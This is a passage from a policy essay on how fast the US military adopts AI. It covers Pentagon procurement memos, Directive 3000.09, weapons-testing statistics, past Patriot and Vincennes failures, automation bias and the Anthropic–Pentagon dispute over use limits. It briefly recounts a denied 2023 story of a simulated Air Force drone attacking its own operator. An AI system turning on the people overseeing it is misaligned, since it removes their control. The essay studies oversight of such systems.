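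Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of 28 September applies the same thinking to individual approvals. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. If an official has not answered within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The department's announcement, published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, qualifies this deadline with "generally".

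Under these rules, an official who refuses approval has to explain why. An official with doubts but no proof may find it easier to grant an interim approval, which the memo allows when testing suggests that the risk is low or manageable. The memo does leave the rules on when forces may use these systems unchanged, and it does not permit anyone to compromise public safety. Refusing to review an identical system twice is sensible, but retraining a recognition program can change its behaviour while the hardware stays the same. Somebody under time pressure then has to decide whether the change is "material".

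Much counter-drone equipment, such as a simple jammer, uses no AI. The memo is still relevant to AI risk because some counter-drone systems have to help a crew tell a hostile drone from a light aircraft within seconds, possibly over the United States.

Two days after signing it, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. He assigned its design to a team called Project Agincourt, led by the former energy trader Owen West and the Navy SEAL Max Strasiser. The two leaders set out a timetable in a 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026) for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They had until 4 December to send the services guidance, including instructions on career fields for robotics, and until 31 December to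 confer with Congress about special purchasing powers. If Congress does not legislate, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo. The Pentagon is to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to reach an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027.

The command has not been set up yet. The president can create it himself, according to the National Law Review, but its commander needs Senate confirmation, and the budget powers that Hegseth wants may require a new law. In the meantime, a small Pentagon office can recommend where to move money and test a faster way of buying. On 1 October, the Army's acting secretary ordered the service to speed up the fielding of several kinds of autonomous system by fiscal year 2028, including "fires", the Army's word for artillery and missiles.

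### What Ukraine has fielded

Ukraine's armed forces have moved faster, with a narrower kind of autonomy. Usually, a pilot flies a small attack drone by video and marks a target on the screen. Software then steers the drone to the target over the last few hundred metres, even if radio jamming cuts the pilot's link. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that this raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10 to 20 per cent to 70 or 80 per cent. At those rates, a unit that used to need five to ten drones for each hit would need fewer than two, which gives soldiers a stronger reason to adopt the software than any memorandum does.

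Yet most drones in that war did not choose their own targets. Paul Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that tens of thousands of drones were on the front lines, that people controlled most of them remotely, and that the drones did not really work together. A person who picks the target before the software takes over can still prevent many wrongful attacks. Since these drones carry small warheads, an error in the last few seconds will rarely kill more than a handful of people. So militaries at war have fielded autonomy fastest in a type of weapon that is individually unlikely to cause an AI disaster.

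### Why the orders keep coming

Hegseth has repeatedly had to order the military to move faster. He issued a memo on drones in July 2025 and set up the counter-drone task force that August to cut timelines "from years to months" (Air Force Times, *Pentagon forms new task force to fast-track counter-drone capabilities*). By April 2026 the Department of War Office of Inspector General had begun to check how far the services were carrying out the task force's guidance (*Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401*, 2026). Hegseth issued another memo in September, and a spokesperson promised that the task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). In November he had to issue a corrected copy, whose changes largely concern which lawyers handle the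 completed reviews (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Each order covered some new ground, but the services would not have needed so many if they had already become fast.

The Replicator programme is a clearer example because it had a numerical target and a deadline. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, promised to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems in the air, at sea and on land within 18 to 24 months. When the 24 months ended in August 2025, press reports put deliveries in the hundreds. The shortfall suggests that even a project with money, a public deadline and the strong support of the Pentagon's leadership could not get new hardware to the forces in the promised numbers. It is weak evidence about the quality of the drones' software.

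Scharre told Rodriguez that AI makes up roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget, and he therefore rejects the idea that the United States and China are in an AI arms race. On a budget of about $900 billion, that would be $9 billion. Hegseth's strategy refers to "hundreds of billions" in private investment. According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, also holds that the department has historically used too little AI.

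However, budget share is a poor guide to how much a military depends on something. A software licence costs far less than a warship, and private investors have already paid to train the language models that Maven uses. Maven helped US forces strike a thousand targets in a day while AI remained a small part of the budget. Scharre's figure is much better evidence that the United States has few autonomous weapons than that AI has little influence on its operations.

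### War as a bad environment for AI

Jon Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* gives a deeper reason than bureaucracy for the armed forces' slow adoption of AI. Commercial AI succeeds in orderly conditions, where data are plentiful, tasks repeat and companies obey the law. War disrupts these conditions because it is rare and confusing, and no authority makes both sides follow rules. An army that replaces a soldier with a machine therefore also needs the people, data and procedures that make the machine useful. Lindsay expects armed forces to use AI mainly in their more orderly settings, and to become more bureaucratic in order to use it.

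He draws on David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. Parnas argued that military software becomes reliable only because people keep repairing it in the field. Programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. The shield would have had to work the first time, in a war of 30 to 90 minutes, against decoys and warheads whose characteristics nobody could know beforehand.

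Lindsay also wrote that war "at machine speed" will always be ten years away. That sounds too confident after the opening day in Iran, even though people still gave the orders. But Maven's success is compatible with his main argument, because the platform works in one of the most orderly places in a war, the headquarters of a rich country with secure offices, steady data feeds and practised routines. His account explains why targeting software has spread much faster than swarms.

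If AI depends on orderly conditions, it will fail when a government deploys it in disorderly ones, so this dependence does not assure safety. Parnas objected that nobody could build a trustworthy missile shield, but that would not stop a determined government from deploying an untrustworthy one.

### What a head start is worth

Even a real delay may do little to change which disaster comes first. Let c be the yearly rate of civilian AI disasters and m the yearly rate of military ones, once each side has the technology. If the armed forces start d years later, then

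chance that the military disaster comes first = e^(−cd) × m / (m + c)

The probability that military AI causes the first disaster is the probability that the civilian head start passes without one, multiplied by the military share of the risk once both sides are using the technology. With invented rates of 5 per cent a year for civilian AI and 10 per cent for military AI, that probability is 67 per cent if the military adopts the technology without delay. A delay of 30 days lowers it to 66 per cent, and a delay of five years lowers it to 52 per cent.

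Large accidents are rare, so a few extra years of civilian use will probably pass without one. Slow procurement is a strong objection only if the delay is very long or civilian disasters are frequent. The formula treats both rates as constant and leaves out one benefit of waiting. If the armed forces use the delay to learn from civilian failures, they might reduce m before they start.

### Slow is not the same as safe

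Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) gives good reasons to doubt that the extra years in slow procurement go into catching mistakes, as people who take comfort in it usually assume. Ding traces several military accidents to the waterfall model, the Pentagon's traditional way of buying software. The military writes down its requirements, a contractor designs and builds the program, and testing comes near the end. The soldiers or sailors who will use the program often get their first real say only then, when changing the design has become slow and expensive. In one study of military aviation mishaps that Ding cites, 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions relevant to safety were made at the earliest stage, when developers settle the concept.

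Keeping users away from developers causes accidents. Developers design confusing screens and controls, and they miss faults because they do not know how people will use the system. When users do find a fault, it is often too late to fix it cheaply. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who tested an early Patriot interface, recalled that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already spent the money, so it fielded the system anyway.

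The deadliest Patriot failure came from a known fault. In February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A tiny rounding error in how the Patriot computer measured time grew the longer the computer ran. After about 100 hours, the clock was off by a third of a second, so the system looked for the missile more than half a kilometre from its actual position. Specialists had already written a correction, but Ding reports that they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without a restart. The new software reached Dhahran the day after the attack, so a faster process could have saved the soldiers.

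### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, near the end of the Iran–Iraq War, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, carrying 290 people to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft and guides missiles, detected the plane soon after take-off.

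Aegis tracked the airliner correctly, recording a steady climb and a civilian identification code. But one operator reported a military code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters, probably because he had left his equipment trained on the airfield, where it picked up a different aircraft. Other sailors then called out that the plane was descending towards the ship.

The large screens in front of the captain showed the airliner's position but not its altitude. To find out whether it was climbing, a sailor had to read its altitude on a small display, wait for the number to change and compare the two readings. Partway through the encounter, the system gave the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a distant American aircraft. According to a later reconstruction, that aircraft was descending, and a sailor who entered the old number would have seen its altitude instead of the airliner's.

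The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings. About seven minutes after it took off, Captain Will Rogers fired two missiles, killing everyone on board. The Navy's investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and attributed the misreadings largely to stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. But they also recommended changing how the displays showed altitude. Ding thinks the process that produced such software had already made its users likely to fail.

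### The Patriots, 2003

The Patriot batteries that took part in the invasion of Iraq had a different problem, because their software mistook friendly aircraft for missiles. On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The device that should have identified it to friendly radars was not working. The Patriot computer classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, because of the way it was descending. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and no working link to other units that might have identified the plane correctly. Believing a missile was diving at them, they fired and killed both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams.

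Ten days later, another Patriot unit's radar showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Interference between several Patriot radars operating close together had probably created the false track. According to Scharre's book *Army of None*, an officer ordered the launchers into a ready state as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. Its missiles struck an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

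None of these systems used machine learning, so their failures are precedents for an AI disaster rather than examples of one. The airliner case would fail the malfunction test, because the tracking data were right. It would pass the contribution test, with almost three times the required deaths. The Patriot shootdowns come much closer to passing the malfunction test, but they killed three people in total. In both cases, the systems had been through the long development that is supposed to make weapons safe.

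### Does faster buying fix this?

Ding's evidence is three accidents and one success, the planning software that the Air Force's Kessel Run unit kept improving during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. We cannot learn from four cases how many programmes used the waterfall model without an accident, or how often quicker methods fail. But the cases do undermine the assumption that a long development process is careful.

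Some current orders resemble Ding's recommendations. Hegseth's strategy calls for giving operators AI and gathering their feedback within days. Project Agincourt is meant to connect operators, developers and manufacturers. If these plans are carried out, new systems may have fewer confusing screens, and crews may not have to wait for a correction as the Dhahran battery did.

But gathering user feedback and skipping testing are separate reforms, though the Pentagon has ordered both in the name of speed. A developer who watches crews struggle with a display during an exercise can fix it before anyone dies. If the first serious trial happens during an air campaign, developers may first learn of a flaw from a report of a wrongful strike. Ding also warns that adapting off-the-shelf commercial products to operators' needs may cost too much. This could be a serious problem for language models, since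 a company with hundreds of millions of customers has little reason to redesign its product for an artillery staff.

### Civilian haste

AI companies face similar pressure because each fears that a rival will release first. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to check new models for dangers, while GPT-4's testers had months. Companies' mistakes can also reach many more people. A new chatbot can reach millions of people on the day of its release, while the Pentagon needs separate approvals to run it on classified networks and has about three million civilian and military staff in total.

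Even under the 30-day target, therefore, the public still uses a new model before the armed forces do. Faults that appear in ordinary use, such as inventing references, will probably become known before a soldier depends on the model. But civilian use exposes very few of the faults that appear only when the model summarises drone surveillance or matches a building to a set of coordinates, because almost no civilians use it for those tasks.

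Civilian industries also vary in how quickly they adopt new systems. Those in which one software error could kill a hundred people, such as airlines and railways, move slowly and generally need a regulator's approval first. Driverless cars are a partial exception, and Scharre mentions fatal accidents in which drivers trusted Tesla's Autopilot too much. Civilian industries hurry most with products that seldom kill many people at once, whereas the armed forces have hurried most with targeting software, which supplies targets for some of their deadliest weapons.

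### Who is faster with which systems

Civilians are ahead in general-purpose models, by weeks if the Pentagon meets its target and by longer if it does not. Civilians are also ahead in vehicles that drive themselves on public roads. The armed forces are slow with large autonomous weapons and cooperative swarms, as Replicator's missed target shows. Scharre expects the shift to swarming warfare to take several decades. The Army has set more ambitious goals for 2028 but has not yet met them.

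Armies at war are the fastest to adopt small autonomous functions that fit onto drones they already fly. They also lead in targeting software, which has no close civilian equivalent for them to wait for. The usual procurement obstacles matter least for this software because it sends proposed targets to crews who already have heavy weapons, so an air force can adopt it without a new bomber, missile or factory. Slow procurement is a persuasive objection when applied to robot weapons, but a military AI disaster could happen without them.

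## Do weapons testing and human-judgment rules stop such failures?

Where slow procurement offers little protection, the main safeguards are tests before use and people who check a system's output during use. The United States has rules on both, which are strictest for weapons that choose their own targets and much looser for software that advises a person.

### From proposal to battlefield

Suppose the US Army wants a loitering munition that searches an area for enemy tanks and attacks them with no operator involved. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets out most of what must happen next. The munition counts as autonomous because it would pick its own targets from a class of vehicles, so three senior officials must approve it before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman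 of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps attacks within a set time and area, and accounts for the risk to people who are not targets. They also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

The contractor and the Army's programme office then test in simulation and on a range whether the munition meets its specification. Later, the Army's test command has ordinary soldiers use it in conditions that should include enemy jamming and deception. For major programmes, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the plan for these operational tests and judges the results. Congress created that office in 1983 so that someone independent of the buyers would assess new weapons.

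Army lawyers review whether a weapon is legal. They ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it would cause needless suffering, and whether troops can aim it only at military targets. They can't answer the last question about a recognition program unless they know how often and in what conditions it is wrong, so their review depends on the testers' data. The review covers only the weapon's intended use and does not clear any particular strike.

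Before the munition reaches the troops, three officials review it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research. They need test results, trained crews, a finished legal review and a way to monitor the weapon in service. Testers must also have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. Any later software change requires new tests to confirm that it has not weakened critical safety features.

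Britain reviews its weapons in a similar way but on a firmer legal basis. It has ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and Article 36 requires it to determine whether a new weapon, "means or method of warfare" would break international law. The United States has not ratified the protocol, so its reviews rest mainly on Pentagon directives, which a defence secretary can rewrite. In Britain, serving military lawyers at a Ministry of Defence centre in Shrivenham do the reviews at several stages of a purchase. They have a stronger argument than their American colleagues for examining targeting software because they can cite the words "method of warfare", although lawyers disagree about what the phrase covers. Neither country routinely publishes its reviews, and in both countries the reviewers work for the organisation that wants the weapon.

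### What 300 clean trials prove

If a weapon fails at a rate p, and its trials are independent, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is

(1 − p)^n

Suppose the munition passes 300 trials without a failure. If its failure rate were 1 per cent, this would happen only about 5 per cent of the time, and less often at higher rates. Testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1 per cent. But a 1 per cent rate would still produce about 100 failures in 10,000 engagements.

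As a rule of thumb, when no trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is three divided by the number of trials. Lowering that limit to one failure in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

These limits are the worst cases consistent with the test results, not forecasts. Engineers also learn from simulations and from tests of single components, and many failures only waste a munition. If one in fifty of the 100 failures hit a crowded place, the same hypothetical share as in the earlier example of wrongful strikes, there would be two such strikes. A military could not rule out those two strikes with 300 trials.

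The calculation also assumes that each trial is an independent sample of the conditions of a real war. Suppose the testers ran 30 trials in each of ten settings, such as desert in the morning or forest in rain, and that the munition has a fault that always appears in some settings and never in others. The testers would then learn little more from 30 trials in one setting than from a single trial. In effect, they would have ten observations, and the fault could still affect about a quarter of the settings in which troops might use the munition.

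In February 2007, six F-22 fighters were crossing the Pacific when their computers crashed at the international date line, taking down navigation and part of their communications. All six got home, and engineers soon fixed the code. Wood (2023) uses the incident in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* to argue for open testing, but accepts that testing military systems is never really complete, because adversaries keep looking for ways to undermine them.

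The Pentagon now wants to reuse more of its test results. Hegseth's September order on counter-drone systems directs officials to use earlier approvals and test data for "comparable decisions", according to the statement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. This only saves needless work when the same jammer is used at two similar bases, but a change of climate or local air traffic may be enough to make earlier results misleading for a recognition program.

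Civilian developers have the same statistical problem. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they kill no more often than American drivers do. A large fleet can drive that distance in ordinary traffic, where people will use the cars. An army can't test its munitions through everyday use in this way. It can run targeting software on 30,000 old drone images in an afternoon, but that won't show what a tired officer does with the software's answers.

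### How safe is safe enough?

An upper limit on the failure rate only helps if someone has decided what rate is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies and AI-safety organisations have taken over this decision. It begins with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb and later developed risk analysis for nuclear power. He proposed as an upper limit a risk that people already accept in everyday life, about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought technologists in a democracy should measure the risks and leave others to judge which are acceptable.

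Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers justify looser standards by citing an arms race with China and speculative dangers of human extinction. They say developers also use engineering terms such as "safety case" without their strict meaning. This could lead to military systems that older safety standards would have ruled out. It could also weaken standards for civilian systems, since each field sets precedents for the other.

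Their account of who sets the thresholds seems only partly right. The directive makes a Pentagon under secretary responsible for setting minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Hegseth, not an AI company, also wrote in January that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. But the directive gives no number. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which lets officials whose main task is to field weapons decide what is acceptable.

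Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as the standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This is a good objection to comparing accuracy scores alone, since a program with fewer errors overall may make them all within a few hours. But a commander who has to choose between software and tired analysts can't ignore how often the analysts are wrong. Established safety practice also didn't prevent the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

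### Fewer people to do the checking

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut the office from 94 people to about 45 and end its contractor support. He expected this to save more than $300 million a year and said the office duplicated work done elsewhere in the department. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

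The armed services run most tests themselves, so the cut may not reduce the number of trials. More likely, fewer independent people will check whether a trial was realistic, or tell Congress if it wasn't. The value of 300 clean trials depends on how realistic they were.

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on AI projects at the Pentagon. It surveyed officials from 10 of more than 300 projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. Six of the 10 said their teams had identified risks in operational use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

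The six teams that identified risks are not necessarily a bad sign, since they may have found risks because they looked for them. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, and the tenets come from a memo, which Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, distinguished from a binding instruction. The three who did not know about monitoring are more worrying, because if a program recognises fewer tanks after the first snowfall, no one will notice unless someone is measuring its performance.

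The division responsible for this work had filled three of its 10 posts by February 2026, leaving about one person for every hundred projects. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with that plan, so reviewers are checking weapons against a standard the department has not fully put into practice.

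### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive permits autonomous weapons, including lethal ones, under certain conditions. Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. An officer could satisfy the rule by studying a valley, judging that only enemy tanks are likely to be there, and launching a munition that attacks an hour later.

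All such weapons need realistic testing, but some are exempt from the senior review. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons; supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships or deployed drones by attacking objects such as missiles and aircraft; and systems that use only non-lethal, non-physical means, such as jamming, against equipment.

The exemption for defensive systems makes military sense, since a crew under missile attack has no time to choose each target. But it would normally also cover a Patriot battery that protects a base, and Patriots have had some of the worst errors documented for any weapon. The exemption applies to attacks on equipment, but an aircraft that the software mistakes for a missile may have people inside.

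In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review, but not the separate testing requirements. Congress has enacted a provision entitled "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09", according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws.

It is unclear how often the Pentagon has used the senior review. In 2019, seven years after the rule took effect, the Congressional Research Service wrote that it knew of no weapon that had gone through the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that when campaigners asked in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. Perhaps no one had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or perhaps the approvals were secret. Either way, the public knows of no weapon that the review stopped.

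The 2023 revision made the process easier to follow by adding a flowchart and a working group to advise on difficult cases. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) saw no major new limits on autonomous weapons. They thought the revision turned a vague procedure into one that officials could complete, which may have made such weapons easier to approve.

### Targeting software falls outside most of it

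The directive does not apply to "systems that are not weapon systems", to unarmed vehicles or to cyber tools. Whether it applies to the Maven Smart System depends on how Maven is classed. The Department of Defense counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it uses autonomy for "cuing potential targets to operators" or for ranking targets that someone has selected. A missile launcher with that function must go through the directive's testing, though not the senior review. If the same function runs on a headquarters computer that sends coordinates to many launchers, the department can decide that the computer is not a weapon and that the directive does not cover it.

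Horowitz and Kahn, who deny that such software is a weapon, can reply that commanders must still obey the law of war whatever their computers suggest, and that the software must still pass ordinary purchasing and security checks. But the wider definition that Bondar and Mande of CSIS favour looks better for preventing a disaster, because a wrong coordinate from a headquarters computer can send a heavy bomb to the same building as a wrong coordinate from the launcher's own software.

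If full coverage meant that three senior officials had to approve every update to a map or data feed, soldiers might spend weeks using information that their own headquarters knew was wrong. A better rule would require realistic tests of the software with its users, and new tests when a change could alter which targets it proposes. The directive already requires something similar for weapons.

### The changes of 2026

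In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its September 2024 targeting doctrine, the official procedures for choosing what US forces attack. It did not announce the change publicly, but Bloomberg reported it in June. In a new chapter on the future, the Pentagon describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action, and expects systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems".

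The difference between approving strikes and monitoring them becomes important when people run out of time. Suppose that a staff can check only 900 of 1,000 proposed targets before the deadline. If each strike needs approval, the other 100 wait. If strikes go ahead unless someone objects, those 100 happen unchecked, and at an error rate of 2 per cent about two of them would hit wrong targets.

The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI and holds commanders responsible whatever tool they use. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but supplies none. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That may accurately describe current practice, since the chapter is about the future. The Joint Staff said the revision came from a multiyear process,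 so it may not be a response to the war in Iran.

Trump's June memorandum set a 3 September deadline for updating Directive 3000.09. No new text appears to be public as of early December. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished the update without releasing it. CSIS notes that the memorandum also requires annual reviews. These could keep the policy current with the technology, but they also give each administration frequent chances to loosen it.

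The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed to put the main requirements into law. In June it added rules to its draft of the 2027 defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association, these repeat the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and make it more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The rules would also create a repository of failures and near misses. They would bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets. The committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

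The repository could be particularly useful because testers learn most about rare faults from near misses, and outsiders can't currently tell whether the Pentagon collects data on them systematically. The records of target selection would help investigators distinguish software errors from human ones, as the malfunction test requires.

Putting the rules into law would also make them harder to set aside. Hegseth's waiver board can set aside department policy such as Directive 3000.09, but not a statute. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that the provision would effectively override the June order if that order removed people from decisions to use lethal force. Senator Mark Kelly, who wrote part of the text, still voted against the whole bill because of its cost and the administration's lack of openness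 about the war in Iran.

None of this is law yet. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The Senate committee had approved its version by 18 to 9, but on 14 July a vote to begin debate in the full Senate failed with 50 in favour and 46 against. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported on 17 November that staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise. According to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*, the Pentagon still planned in early December to discuss proposals with Congress that month, which suggests the bill was not final.

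If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, the bills expire. But the provisions could soon return, because the Democrats won both chambers in November. Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill that much of the Senate text is based on, is in line to chair the committee.

Another part of the Senate bill, section 917, may weaken independent testing. It would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command would probably understand drones better than a general test office does, but it would also have a stronger interest than any other organisation in finding that its drones work.

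### Limits that a supplier sets

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about another possible safeguard, a supplier's own restrictions on use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, based his argument partly on reliability. According to NDTV, the company held that its technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that a person should make the final decision to use force. The word "yet" implies that better test results could change the company's position on the first point.

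A supplier has an advantage in making such a judgment because it sees how its model fails across a vast number of civilian tasks, but it does not see most of what its military customers do on classified networks. The Pentagon also reasonably objects to letting a company decide which lawful operations an elected government may carry out, especially if the company could change its terms during a war. Starr's principle counts against Anthropic too, because a company that sets the limit on acceptable risk is doing more than measuring risk.

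The Pentagon's alternative was to allow "any lawful use". But US law does not ban autonomous weapons, so this standard leaves the limits to Directive 3000.09, which the department wrote and can waive or rewrite. The strongest argument for the Senate provisions is that they would let elected legislators set the limits, rather than the supplier or the Pentagon.

Even a complete victory for Anthropic would have done little to reduce the risk from targeting software. US forces used Claude in the Iran campaign while people gave the orders, and a ban on fully autonomous weapons allows this use. Such a ban protects against a bad recommendation only if the person who receives it notices that it is bad.

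### Does a person in the chain catch errors?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to such recommendations. Participants first identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation, which they were told came from a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. The researchers also varied how much testing the adviser was said to have had, and measured what each participant knew about AI.

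People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and people's confidence in their own ability also affected whether they switched.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that the force needs to become "AI literate" because service members will have to decide when to rely on these systems. If the experiment reflects what happens in armies, a short introductory course could lead sceptics to trust the software too much. Training would also have to show operators the cases in which their own system fails.

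The participants were members of the public with little training and nothing at stake, so we can't infer from the study how often a targeting officer would accept a false recommendation. A 1999 laboratory study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gives a better idea of how large the effect can be. Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who faced the same events without an aid.

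People are still useful as a check. The students with the aid caught most of the events that it missed, and in war a reviewer who catches 59 per cent of wrongful strikes saves many lives. But an army can't assume that people will spot errors as well with the software as they did without it. Testers need to plant false targets in an exercise run at wartime speed and count how many the staff accept.

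Reviewers also need information that the software doesn't have. Suppose a program is wrong about 10 per cent of buildings and a reviewer misses 10 per cent of those errors. Together they wrongly approve one building in a hundred. But if both use the same out-of-date map, even a careful reviewer will miss nearly every error that comes from the map. The technology scholar Kevin Baker, whom O'Shaughnessy and Oyer quote, blames the Minab strike on a database that people had failed to update.

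*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes how this happens without any AI. In August 2009, Ray Ramos led an American Ranger platoon through a long firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to fire. "Every input I had pointed in the same direction," he writes. But they fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

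Ramos concludes that people should make such decisions, using information from machines. He thinks software might have flagged a contradiction in his reports, but that a machine can't judge intent in close combat, where a crouching child may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. But his own mistake is equally good evidence that human judgment fails when every source agrees, so it supports keeping a person in the chain only if that person has some independent way to doubt the reports.

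He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered places, such as the open ocean or high altitude. Simple surroundings make objects easier to detect, but the *Vincennes* and Patriot errors involved targets in the sky. An airliner or a ferry also carries far more people than most single targets in a ground battle, so one error may be most likely to kill a hundred people in the settings that look safest for autonomy.

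### Do commanders reject unreliable weapons?

Armed forces have their own reasons to want reliable systems. A weapon that fails wastes ammunition, gives away a position and may kill the people who fire it. Wood discusses a 2023 story about an Air Force drone that supposedly attacked its own operator in a simulation. The Air Force said no such simulation took place. Wood argues that if a real drone had behaved this way in testing, it would have failed the review, and the testers would have done their job by finding out. He adds that soldiers will use such systems only if they trust them, and that trust requires developers to be open about faults. The special operators in Somalia who disconnected an early version of Maven acted on the same incentive.

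This is a serious argument against the view that generals will field anything. It works best for faults that users notice and suffer from themselves. A crew knows at once if a munition turns back towards its launcher, but may record a successful strike if the munition hits a house in another country because the software mistook a family's van for a missile launcher.

Suppose engineers can set a recognition program in one of two ways. On the cautious setting, it misses ten of every hundred enemy rocket launchers and marks one civilian truck as a launcher. On the bold setting, it misses two launchers and marks five trucks. A commander whose troops are under rocket fire has a strong reason to choose the bold setting, and can sincerely call it more reliable. The people in the four extra trucks may be attacked as a result, and they have no part in the choice.

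Militaries also have an incentive to protect foreign civilians, though a weaker one. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal restricted air strikes in Afghanistan because he believed that civilian deaths were helping the Taliban. The law of war also requires care, and the Department of Defense counts excessive harm to bystanders as an "unintended engagement" that its weapons must be designed to avoid. These pressures depend on someone learning that the victims were civilians. They are also probably stronger in a long campaign to win a population's support than in the first days of a war against another state, when commanders worry most about the enemy's remaining missiles.

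## Was the Minab school strike already an AI disaster?

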